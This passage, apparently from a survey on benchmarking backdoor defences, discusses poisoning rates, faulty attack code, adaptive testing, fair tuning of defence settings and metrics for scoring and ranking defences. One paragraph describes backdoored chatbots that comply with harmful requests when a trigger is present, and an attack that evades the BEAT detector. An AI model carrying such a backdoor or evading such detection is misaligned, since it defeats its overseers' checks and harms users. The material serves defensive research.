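For defences that filter the training data, the ASR after the defence mostly rose with the poisoning rate. A filter tends to miss more poisoned images when there are more of them. But for fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and two other defences that retrain a finished model on clean images, the ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues explain that heavy poisoning makes the difference between poisoned and clean examples larger, and a defence can exploit that difference. Against SIG, for example,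 ANP found 328 neurons to delete at a poisoning rate of 5% and 466 at 10%.

ABL shows the effect most clearly. It relies on a gap in learning speed that widens as the poisoning rate rises. This is why the 500 examples it set aside against LC, a clean-label attack, were all clean at a rate of 5% and all poisoned at 10%. A tester who used only one of these rates would conclude either that ABL does not work at all or that it finds the poison perfectly.

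Wu and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning against the same attack. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored network correctly classified 99% of the clean images set aside for it at a 5% poisoning rate, but 92% at 10%. They suggest that a network which already fits the clean images hardly changes during fine-tuning on them, so the backdoor survives. At 10% the fit is worse, so fine-tuning changes the weights more and damages the backdoor.

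The drop to 92% may have a simpler cause. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so a clean-label attacker who poisons 10% of the training set puts the trigger on every image of the target class. The network never sees that class without the trigger, and may well fail to recognise many of its clean images. At 5%, half of the class is still clean. Some of the difference between the two rates may therefore come from poisoning the whole target class, which would not happen in a dirty-label attack that takes its images from other classes. A real attacker would also have a reason to avoid the 10% rate, because the owner might notice that the model had trouble with one class.

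The averages that Abad and colleagues report for CIFAR-100 need similar care. After a repair method called NAD, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 33.2% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 20.5% at 5%. The second average leaves out Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks, because it cannot reach a 5% poisoning rate on that dataset.

Testing at a single poisoning rate can therefore determine which kind of defence performs best. A rate of 10% is likely to favour fine-tuning over filtering. The papers in the survey mostly use 1% or 5%, and only about one in 20 tests a rate as low as 0.5%. Running every attack at several rates and reporting the results for each rate separately would be better, since a defender does not know how much of the data an attacker has poisoned.

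### Checking that the attacks work

A defence deserves credit for a low ASR only if the ASR was high without it. On MNIST, Abad and colleagues measured ASRs of 0.07% to 0.17% for Narcissus with no defence. AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single pattern designed to mislead the network on most images, had ASRs of 2.7% to 5.9%. Both attacks also failed on ImageNet-1K, but AdvDoor's average ASR on CIFAR-100 was above 95% with every network. Even a defence with no effect would appear to stop an attack that had already failed, so Abad and colleagues left ineffective attacks out of some comparisons.

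The same attack can work or fail depending on the dataset, the network and the poisoning rate. The next table gives some of Tajalli and colleagues' results without any defence. ResNet-18 is a common image network, and ViT-Small is a small vision transformer, which has a different architecture.

| Attack | Dataset | Network | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.3% | 92.2% |
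| Adap-Patch | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5% | 30.1% |
| Adap-Patch | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.3% | 2.98% |
| Adap-Patch | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 5% | 66.7% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5% | 98.5% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 5% | 22.1% |

Adap-Patch works much better at the lower rate on CIFAR-10 and much better at the higher rate on CIFAR-100, so a tester cannot assume that an attack that succeeds in one run will succeed in the others. Failed attacks can also look stealthy, because a network that never learned the backdoor shows little trace of it. Tajalli and colleagues repeated their analysis without the runs that had an ASR below 60%, which removed 15 of 76, and then without those below 80%, which removed 25. There is no natural threshold, so a tester should choose one before running the defences. A failed run should be dropped for all defences, so that none gains from being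 tested on a different set of attacks.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, that attacks depend heavily on how the victim trains the model. They first reproduced published attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time in the original setting, which used a variant of an older network called AlexNet, but as little as 18% of the time with ResNet-18. Data augmentation, which is standard practice, made all the attacks they tested less effective. An attack that works only when the victim trains in an unusual way may still belong in a test suite, but its results should not count as evidence about ordinary training.

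Some attacks look stronger than they are because of errors in their code. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports several such errors in attacks on federated learning, where many parties train one model together by sending updates to a central server instead of sharing their data. Most of the programs they checked added the trigger after rescaling the image for the network, but a real attacker has to add it before. The official program for the A3FL attack also allowed input values from −2 to 2, although valid inputs in that set-up lie between 0 and 1. When Dao and colleagues corrected the range, the attack became much less effective. The program for another attack, Neurotoxin, used the same dataset to train the backdoor and to test it. The program for a third attack, 3DFed, implemented a defence incorrectly, which made that defence worse at detecting malicious updates.

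The ICLR 2026 version of *BackFed* concludes that such errors inflated the published results of several attacks, and that several popular methods have limited success under standard settings. A defence tested against a faulty attack may succeed only because the attack is weak, or fail because the attack does something no real attacker could do.

Unusual assumptions can have the same effect as errors. In DBA, a distributed attack, each malicious party plants one piece of the trigger. In the original tests, all these parties took part in the same training rounds. When Dao and colleagues had the server pick parties at random, which is more realistic, DBA's average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for an ordinary fixed trigger with the same number of pixels. DBA did better again when they restored the original arrangement.

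Testers should also try the trigger on an unpoisoned model. IBA, another attack in federated learning, computes its trigger by searching for patterns that mislead the network. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was up to 60% before any poisoning. A defence could remove the backdoor completely and still leave an ASR that high, because the trigger can work through the network's ordinary weaknesses alone.

### What an adaptive test establishes

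The attacks described so far do not depend on the defence being tested. An adaptive test measures how well a defence holds up against an attacker who knows about it. Most thinking about such tests comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors in a model that has no backdoor. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because a widely used method will not stay secret. They regard success against attackers who are unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. The adaptive attacker must still stay within the defence's threat model, because an attack outside it does not refute the defence's claim.

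An adaptive test gives stronger evidence when the attack succeeds than when it fails. One successful attack within the threat model is enough to show that the defence is vulnerable. A failed attack shows only that this particular attempt did not work. For a defence $d$, let $S$ be all the attacks that its threat model allows and $A$ the ones that the testers tried. Then

$$\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}(d,a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in S}\mathrm{ASR}(d,a).$$

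The test measures the left side, but the defender wants to know the right side. Nobody can try every attack in $S$, so the size of the gap is unknown. It depends on how good the testers' attacks were, and in most papers the testers also designed the defence.

This makes adaptive results hard to compare. Suppose one team spends a week attacking its own defence and reaches an ASR of 10%, while another spends three months on a different defence and reaches 30%. The second defence could easily be the better one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that such testing cannot be automated. The survey's figure of 58% counts papers that considered an adaptive attacker,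 but it does not measure how much effort went into the attack. Despite their names, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are not adaptive against every defence. They aim to hide poisoned images in the features, so running them against a defence that inspects only the weights would not be an adaptive test.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) offers a workable compromise for adversarial examples. It runs the same four attacks on every model, with no settings to tune, and lists the results on a public leaderboard. If anyone finds a more damaging attack on a particular model, a separate column shows the worse result. The software also warns when the standard attacks may be unreliable for a model, so people know where an adaptive test is most needed.

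A backdoor suite could use the same two columns. The first would give results on the common attacks, for ranking defences, and the second would give the highest ASR anyone had achieved within the threat model. This suite would take more work to maintain, because testers can compute adversarial examples for a finished model but usually have to train a new model for each new backdoor attack. An empty second column should count as missing evidence, since it may only mean that nobody has tried.

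### What to record for each attack

Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting each attack's threat model, poisoning rate, clean accuracy and ASR, along with the traces it leaves in the input, features and parameters. The threat model should include, for example, whether malicious parties act at the same time, which made a large difference to DBA. The ASR should come with two reference values, one from a backdoored model without a defence and one from an unpoisoned model given inputs with the trigger.

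The record of each attack should give the number of poisoned examples as well as the poisoning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success at a fixed poisoning rate can depend strongly on the size of the dataset. For a clean-label attack, the record should also give the share of the target class that is poisoned.

The attacker's choice of which images to poison can also matter. Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three methods that use a clean model's confidence in each image. The choice affected the ASR at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference in most cases at 10%. A suite should therefore repeat attacks at low rates with different random selections and keep a list of the poisoned images, as Tajalli and colleagues' software does.

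Some attacks use a stronger trigger at test time than in training. By one standard measure of distance, Adap-Patch changed the CIFAR-10 test images about three times as much as the training images, so the record should describe both triggers. The record should also include the attacker's overhead. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which deals with parties that hold different information about the same people, recommends judging attacks partly by their overhead, because a high ASR alone does not make an attack practical. The record also needs the version of the attack's code and any corrections to it. For example, A3FL results from before and after the fix to its input range are results for different attacks.

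## Setting the defences' parameters fairly

Almost every defence has settings, such as a learning rate or a pruning threshold, and the choice of settings can change which of two defences performs better. Wu and Wang tried ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the backdoored network a little longer on clean images, at two learning rates on CIFAR-10. Against BadNets it left an ASR of 11.70% at a rate of 0.01 and 2.95% at 0.02. Fine-pruning left 5.34%, so it removes the backdoor better than fine-tuning only at the lower rate. The higher rate also reduced accuracy (a CA of 87.23%, against 90.48% at the lower rate and 92.18% for fine-pruning), and a table with only one of the two rates would not show this trade-off.

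### How much the settings matter

For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues varied one important setting in each of six defences and measured ASR and CA against BadNets and Blended, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. Three of the six prune neurons: ANP, CLP (which chooses neurons by their weights alone) and EP (which uses the distribution of their activations). The pruning settings had a very strong effect on both ASR and CA, as one would expect, since removing too few neurons leaves the backdoor in place and removing too many damages the network.

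NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and then trains the original to imitate the copy. CA fell severely when imitation was weighted heavily, but NAD could not reduce the ASR of the Blended attack when the weight was light.

ABL and I-BAU varied little. I-BAU searches for small changes to the input that mislead the network, and trains the network to resist them. Wu and colleagues attribute the steady results to both methods making the network unlearn examples that they have identified or reconstructed as poisoned. But steady results on two attacks don't guarantee that a defence will work against others. Against LC at the same poisoning rate, ABL had set aside only clean images, so changing the strength of unlearning could hardly have helped.

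Wu and Wang had concluded that ANP, their own method, is not sensitive to its settings. The two findings are compatible because Wu and Wang varied other settings: the weight $\alpha$ on clean accuracy and the limit $r$ on the alterations. Against BadNets, ANP worked well with $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6 and $r$ from 0.2 to 0.7. Their results against Blended are less reassuring. The table gives the ASR after ANP for two values of $r$ and different numbers of steps in the search for the most harmful alteration.

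| Steps | ASR with $r=0.1$ | ASR with $r=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.19% | 0.46% |
| 2 | 13.40% | 1.30% |
| 5 | 1.06% | 5.30% |
| 10 | 0.90% | 31.34% |

More steps help when $r$ is small and hurt when it is large, so the best value of each setting depends on the other. Setting $r = 0.4$ is well within the range that looked safe against BadNets, but with ten steps it leaves an ASR of 31.34%.

CA stayed between 92.72% and 94.28% in all eight runs. A defender with clean images can measure CA but not ASR, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. To that defender, the run that removed the backdoor (93.44% CA) would have looked the same as the run that mostly left it in place (93.62%). A tester who has the trigger can tell them apart, so a comparison has to limit how the tester uses it.

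### Published defaults

The simplest protocol is to download each defence's official code, keep its default settings, and run it on every attack, dataset and network in the test. This measures how well the defence works for a user who installs it and trusts its designers' choices.

Abad and colleagues used the defences' default settings in all their experiments. They found that designers had mostly chosen these settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation. A tester who tuned the defences would have to invent a strategy, and if it relied on the attack success rate, a real defender could not use it because they would not know the attack. Abad and colleagues call defaults "the only fair (and realistic)" option, but admit that using them probably led them to underestimate several defences.

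Default parameters favour some defences over others because designers tuned them on particular attacks and datasets. Most of the surveyed defences rely on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so many defaults probably suit small images. Running them on ImageNet-1K partly tests how closely the designers' experiments resembled the new ones. Using defaults also favours defences whose designers used the same attacks as the tester. It especially favours a new defence in the paper that introduces it, because its defaults were tuned on the same experiments used to compare it with older methods.

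The default is not always clear, either. ANP did not converge on MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, with its usual limit of 0.4, so Wu and Wang halved the limit. BaDExpert, a filter for incoming inputs, uses a learning rate of 0.0001 for one network and 0.000001 for another, so a tester using a third network has no default to follow.

A bad result with default settings can be hard to interpret. Changing I-BAU's setting made little difference on CIFAR-10 in BackdoorBench, but Abad and colleagues found that I-BAU with default settings reduced CA to nearly zero on ImageNet-1K. Either the method does not scale to large datasets or the default is wrong for them, and we cannot tell which from a run with the default.

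### A score for consistency across datasets

To measure how well defaults carry over from one dataset to another, Abad and colleagues introduced the mean absolute difference score (MADS). An experiment here is one combination of conditions, such as a given attack, network and poisoning rate, which the tester repeats on each of $K$ datasets. For a defence $d$ and $E$ such experiments, the score is

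$$\mathrm{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,K}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\mathrm{ASR}_{d,e,i}-\mu_{d,e}\right|,$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_{d,e,i}$ is the ASR on dataset $i$ and $\mu_{d,e}$ is the average over the datasets. A low score means that the ASR hardly changes from one dataset to the next.

Suppose a defence leaves ASRs of 0%, 6% and 30% on three datasets in one experiment. Their average is 12%, and they differ from it by 12, 6 and 18 points, an average distance of 12 points. In a second experiment the ASRs are 4%, 10% and 16%, which gives an average distance of 4 points. The MADS is the average of these two distances, 8 points.

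A defence that does nothing, leaving an ASR of 100% on every dataset in both experiments, has a perfect MADS of 0. So does one that damages every model so badly that it gives the same answer for every input, as long as that answer is not the attacker's target class. In practice, the three defences with scores near zero were I-BAU and two methods that work during training, Trap and Replace and PDB. Abad and colleagues point out that on ImageNet-1K the first two left almost no clean accuracy and PDB failed completely.

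Another weakness of MADS is that it is affected by differences in an attack's own strength between datasets. AdvDoor almost always fails on MNIST and almost always works on CIFAR-100. If a tester includes both, a defence with no effect gets a bad MADS of about 45 points on that attack, purely because AdvDoor's strength varies. MADS also doesn't measure sensitivity to settings directly, since the settings never change. It could be useful alongside the average ASR and CA, for defences that do well on both and for attacks that work on every dataset.

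### An equal tuning budget

If defaults are arbitrary, the tester can replace them. Abad and colleagues themselves recommend that anyone who tunes one defence should put the same effort into tuning the others. A protocol that does so goes as follows:

1. Divide the attacks into development attacks and held-out attacks.
2. Write down what counts as the best setting, for example the lowest average ASR among settings that cost at most two points of CA.
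3. Give every defence the same budget for trying settings on the development attacks.
4. Freeze the winning setting and run it once on the held-out attacks.

The limit on CA in the second step keeps the search from choosing a setting that ruins the model's clean accuracy. The result is an estimate of how well a defence can work when its user has tuned it on known attacks.

Giving each defence the same tuning effort can mean allowing the same number of trials or the same computing time. With 27 trials, a tester can try 27 values of a single setting but only three values each of three settings, so limiting trials favours defences with few settings. Limiting computing time favours fast defences. In Wu and Wang's timings, one run took about 94 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning, 242 for ANP and 1,427 for fine-pruning. An hour would therefore allow 38 trials of fine-tuning, 14 of ANP and two of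 fine-pruning. For a ranking, it seems better to give each defence the same number of trials and report computing time separately, unless the people who will use the results are short of time.

Chance also affects which setting a tester chooses. Abad and colleagues ran defences ten times each against BadNets on CIFAR-100, and the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. If a tester runs each setting once and keeps the best, the result is partly luck, and a defence with erratic results benefits more than one with steady results. Repeating each trial helps, but it adds to an already long computing time. The 2,798 successful runs in their study took more than 170 days of computing with one setting per defence, and trying ten settings for every run would have taken over 1,700 days.

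### Holding out one attack family at a time

The result of a single split between development and held-out attacks depends heavily on which attacks fall in each group. If one version of BadNets is used for development and another is held out, the defence is tested on an attack very similar to one it was tuned on. The third protocol therefore splits the attacks by family. The tester sets one family aside, tunes the defence on all the others, freezes the setting and measures the ASR on the family left out. The tester then repeats this until each family has been left out once.

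This measures how well a defence handles a kind of attack that was not used to choose its settings, much like the situation a real defender faces. It favours defences that work against many kinds of trigger with one setting. However, the rotation can produce a different setting for each family, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any single configuration a defender could install. To recommend one configuration, the tester has to tune again on all these families and check the result on attacks not used in the rotation.

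Wu and Wang make an argument of this kind for ANP. They write that a defender who expects an unknown attack could tune $\alpha$ on BadNets, find that 0.2 works well, and keep it. With that value, ANP reduced the ASR of Blended to 0.46%. This result is a good sign, but it falls short of a held-out test because they had already compared ANP's results at different settings under several attacks. The argument also covers only $\alpha$, and the table above shows how much the result against Blended depends on $r$ and the number of steps.

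### Oracle tuning

In oracle tuning, the tester tries every setting against an attack and reports the one that worked best against that same attack. If $\Theta$ is the set of settings with acceptable clean accuracy, the reported figure is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{oracle}}(d,a)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathrm{ASR}(d,a,\theta).$$

For ANP against Blended, picking the best of the eight runs above would give a figure of 0.46%. No real defender can choose this way, because finding the setting that disarms the trigger requires having the trigger. The figure is an upper bound on how well the defence can perform with the settings tried. It favours defences with many sensitive settings, because they have more chances for one setting to suit the attack by luck.

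Oracle tuning is still useful for diagnosing why a defence fails. If some setting allowed I-BAU to remove backdoors on ImageNet-1K while preserving accuracy, its failure there would be due to the default setting. If a wide search found no such setting, the problem would more likely be the method itself.

It can rank defences in the wrong order. In the following invented example, two defences each have a threshold with three possible values. The figures are ASRs in per cent, and CA is acceptable throughout.

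| Defence | Threshold | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | 1 | 70 | 55 |
| A | medium | 30 | 3 | 40 |
| A | high | 60 | 45 | 2 |
| B | low | 6 | 20 | 18 |
| B | medium | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| B | high | 14 | 10 | 15 |

With oracle tuning, defence A gets the low threshold for BadNets, the medium one for Blended and the high one for WaNet. Its ASRs are 1%, 3% and 2%, an average of 2%. Defence B's are 6%, 10% and 11%, an average of 9%, so A does much better.

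The tester now holds out one attack at a time and chooses the threshold with the lowest average ASR on the other two. When BadNets is held out, A's average ASR on Blended and WaNet is 62.5% at the low threshold, 21.5% at the medium and 23.5% at the high. The tester therefore picks medium, which gives A an ASR of 30% on BadNets. The same procedure picks the low threshold when Blended is held out, giving an ASR of 70%, and the medium threshold when WaNet is held out, giving 40%. A's average ASR across the three held-out attacks is 46.7%.

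For B, the medium threshold is best all three times, with ASRs of 9%, 12% and 11%, an average of 10.7%. So B is far better for anyone who does not know the attack in advance. Not knowing the attack raises B's ASR by less than two points, compared with almost 45 for A.

Default settings could also mislead here. If A's designers had developed it on Blended, they would have made the medium threshold the default and reported an ASR of 3%.

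A comparison should therefore rank defences by their held-out results, and can report the default and oracle results alongside them. The gap between default and held-out results shows whether the designers chose good default parameters. Comparing held-out with oracle results shows how much worse a defence does when its parameters are set without knowing the attack.

### Thresholds from clean data alone

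Some settings need no tuning on attacks because the designers supply a rule for choosing the value instead of a fixed number. Such rules suit detectors, which score each input and reject it if the score passes a threshold. A defender with clean data can see how ordinary inputs score and set the threshold accordingly.

In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) start with a finished model that may have a backdoor. They briefly train one copy on clean images with deliberately wrong labels, so that it mostly forgets its normal task but still responds to the trigger. They train another copy on correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. If the first copy agrees with the original model's answer and the second does not, the input probably contains a trigger and gets a low score. To set the threshold, they suggest scoring the clean images and using the 1st percentile, so that about 1% of ordinary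 inputs fall below it.

Xie and colleagues also tried one fixed threshold for every attack on CIFAR-10. All ASRs stayed under 20%, and CA fell by no more than five points. This is encouraging, but a fixed threshold relies on scores keeping the same scale from one model to the next, and they expect that different models may need different thresholds. Their threshold, −0.003, is also puzzling because their published formula never produces a negative score. Their code presumably transforms the score first, so anyone reusing the threshold has to start from the code.

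For their main results, they instead set the threshold separately for each attack so that exactly 1% of clean inputs were rejected, and the average ASR was 5.1%. This is not oracle tuning, since the choice does not depend on the ASR. But the other filters in the same table seem to have had different false-alarm rates. STRIP lowered the average CA by 9.3 points, which suggests that it rejected about a tenth of the clean inputs. A threshold that rejected fewer of them would have improved STRIP's CA and probably worsened its ASR. A comparison of several input filters should hold them all to the same false-alarm rate.

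A percentile rule also works for language models. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) defend against backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Their detector, BEAT, joins each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. It then scores the prompt by how much the model's reply differs from its usual refusal, and a high score means the prompt probably contains a trigger. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of benign prompts, which should give a false alarm rate of 5%. On other benign prompts, the rate was 5% for a Llama model and 7% to 8% for a Mistral model, while BEAT caught at least 99% of the triggered prompts. The Mistral result is not evidence against the rule, because with about 100 prompts to set the threshold and about 100 more to check it, chance could move the measured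 rate by about three percentage points.

Such a rule controls the false alarm rate only for inputs like those the defender used to set it, and it doesn't limit missed triggers. Yi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the stored request and trains the model to keep refusing it even when the trigger is present. Triggered prompts then scored higher than untriggered ones only about 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A threshold at the 95th percentile would still have produced roughly 5% false alarms, so the defender would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Yi and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because a defender can keep the request secret and change it at random.

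### Settings that depend on the poisoning rate

A defender with only a suspect training set cannot take a percentile of clean scores, and usually has to rely on a rule of thumb or a guess at the poisoning rate. Even Meta-Sift needs the rate to find all the poisoned images.

Pal and colleagues avoid the problem by designing a score that is meant to be positive for poisoned examples and negative for clean ones. It works like the score in SCALE-UP, except that it subtracts a point each time brightening changes the prediction and is computed only from the part of the image that a trigger would occupy. The threshold is therefore fixed at zero, whatever the poisoning rate, and users don't have to choose it.

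When a method does need the poisoning rate, supplying the true figure is a mild form of oracle tuning, since the attacker chose it and the defender can only guess. A fairer test gives the method one fixed guess and varies the true rate. The results then include the effect of wrong guesses, which make a filter such as Spectral Signatures leave poisoned images in the training set or throw away clean ones.

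## Scoring a defence and ranking several

Running every defence against every attack gives a tester hundreds of ASRs and clean accuracies. To find the best defence, the tester has to combine these into a score for each run and then turn the scores into a ranking, and the method used at either step can change which defence comes first.

### Robust accuracy

ASR misses some of the damage a trigger can do. The repaired digit classifier described earlier labelled 36 of 900 triggered digits as zeros, an ASR of 4%. Suppose it labelled 720 correctly and the other 144 as some third digit. ASR doesn't count those 144 errors, which make up 16% of the triggered digits. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class, here 80%. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, because none of these inputs truly belongs to the target class.

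Wu and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other for 12 attacks and 16 defences on four datasets. The shortfall from 100% was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes, up to Tiny ImageNet with 200. They conclude that a defence has more trouble restoring the right label when there are more labels to choose from. But part of the shortfall on Tiny ImageNet arises because their ordinary model classified only 57.81% of clean images correctly, so even a perfect repair would fall about 42 points short. Low clean accuracy can't explain the result on traffic signs, where the ordinary model was more accurate than on CIFAR-10 and the shortfall was still larger. Comparing robust accuracy with an unpoisoned model's accuracy on the same images is safer than comparing it with 100%.

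### Scores that combine ASR and clean accuracy

The most common combined score is the defence effectiveness rate (DER). If $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}$ are the drops in ASR and CA that the defence causes, then

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}})+1}{2}.$$

Wu and colleagues added the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the drop in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy, $G_{\mathrm{RA}}$:

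$$\mathrm{RIR}=\frac{\max(0,G_{\mathrm{RA}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}})+1}{2}.$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. This is easy to forget. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) leaves the DER of the undefended model blank in its table of results, where 0.5 would have given readers a baseline. (It also prints a formula for DER that can give negative values, presumably by mistake.)

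DER can also score a useless network higher than no defence, which is a worse problem. Suppose a defence cuts ASR from 95% to 0 but also cuts CA from 90% to 10%, because the network now classifies every picture as a frog. Its DER is (0.95 − 0.80 + 1)/2 = 0.575, while doing nothing scores 0.5. RIR correctly gives this defence a low score, about 0.14 if robust accuracy was 4% beforehand. Robust accuracy rises only to about 11%, because one in nine of the triggered pictures is a frog.

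Other scores use different arithmetic. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, measure repairs by "fidelity":

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{CA}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{CA}_{\text{before}}}.$$

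*BUZz* (2019), which is about adversarial examples, measures how much accuracy a user loses in going from an undefended model in peacetime to a defended model under attack. If $p$ is the original clean accuracy, $\gamma$ the drop that the defence causes and $\alpha$ the attacker's success rate against the defence, the loss is

$$\delta=\gamma+(p-\gamma)\alpha.$$

The Anti-BAD Challenge, a contest on removing backdoors from language models, has two published scores. Its *Tasks and Application Scenarios* page gives clean-task utility minus ASR, while its leaderboard (Anti-BAD Challenge, 2026) uses the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation. The table applies all of these to four invented outcomes, taking utility as CA and mitigation as 1 − ASR.

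| | No defence | Every picture a frog | Weak defence | Good repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR / CA | 95% / 90% | 0% / 10% | 80% / 90% | 5% / 88% |
| DER | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.940 |
| CA minus ASR | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Fidelity | 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| $\delta$ (lower is better) | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.064 |

All five scores rate the frog model above no defence. That would make sense if every input carried a trigger, which is the situation $\delta$ describes. Most users will rarely or never see a trigger, and for them a model with 10% accuracy is useless. Giving CA more weight would fix this example, but the right weight depends on how often triggers appear, which nobody knows in advance. It is simpler to set a maximum loss of CA, disqualify any defence that exceeds it, and compare the others on ASR.

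This problem arose in TrojAI's contest for language models. The entry with the lowest ASR (40.5%) scored 25% on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. That entry ranked sixth out of seven on fidelity. The winner left the ASR at 66% but scored 58% on MMLU.

DER also depends on how strong the attack was initially. A perfect defence scores 0.975 against an attack with an ASR of 95% and 0.8 against one with 60%, so averaging DER over attacks penalises defences tested on weak ones. Fidelity avoids this by dividing by the initial ASR, but when the initial ASR is close to zero, small changes cause large swings in the score. If an attack's ASR rises from 2% to 3%, for example, fidelity is about −0.5.

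### Detectors and the effect of rarity

For a detector that inspects whole models, the true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a model raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

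TrojAI first scored detectors by cross entropy, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 99.99% gets 9.2, though both raise the same false alarm. Reese and colleagues report that the teams spent a lot of time calibrating their probabilities and learned to clip the extreme ones. The programme then switched to AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

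AUC takes no account of how rare backdoors are. Imagine 10,000 models, of which 1% have a backdoor, and a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 backdoored models, along with 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the models have a backdoor,

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

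In a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1% of models are backdoored, the false positive rate has to be below 1% for even half of the alarms to be correct.

A detector with a higher AUC can be less useful. Suppose detector E gives 60% of backdoored models higher scores than any clean model, and scatters the other 40% at random among the clean ones. Its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Detector F scores every backdoored model above 90% of the clean models but below the remaining 10%, for an AUC of 0.9. With E, a user can catch 60% of the backdoors without a false alarm. With F, a user must flag 10% of the clean models before catching any backdoors, so if 1% of models are backdoored, at most about 9% of the alarms are correct. When backdoors are rare, it is better to compare true positive rates at a fixed low false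 positive rate, such as 1%. This requires clean models in the test. Abad and colleagues describe trying three detectors on ten poisoned models, which can measure only the true positive rate.

### Detection and removal on the same scale

A detector's warning only helps if someone acts on it. A tester can therefore compare a detector with a repair method only when both include a decision to accept each model unchanged, repair it, or reject it.

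In this invented example, 1% of models have a backdoor with an ASR of 95%. The detector has the same error rates as before. The repair method lowers the ASR to 4% and reduces the CA of any model, clean or not, by two points. A rejected model counts as having an ASR of zero.

| Policy | Average ASR of backdoored models | Average loss of CA | Models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95% | 0 | 0 |
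| Repair everything | 4% | 2 points | 0 |
| Reject flagged models | 4.75% | 0 | 5.9% |
| Repair flagged models | 8.55% | 0.12 points | 0 |

Repairing every model and rejecting the flagged ones stop nearly the same number of attacks. Someone choosing from a large library of similar models would probably prefer to reject a few. A company with one model and no replacement would have no model if it rejected that one, so losing two points of CA may be a small loss by comparison. Repairing only flagged models almost eliminates that loss but roughly doubles the ASR. Reporting only the detector's error rates and the repair's ASR would have hidden this choice.

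Input filters need a similar convention. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, put filters and removal methods in one table of DERs by counting a rejected clean image as an error and a rejected triggered image as a failed attack. Measuring accuracy only on the inputs that a filter accepts can make the filter look as if it improves the model. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and a filter rejects 50 of the correctly classified images and 50 of the misclassified ones. The model's accuracy is 94% without the filter and 98.9% on the images the filter accepts, but 89% if rejected images count as errors. This stricter rule may be too harsh where a person can examine the rejected inputs, since a delay often does less harm than a wrong answer.

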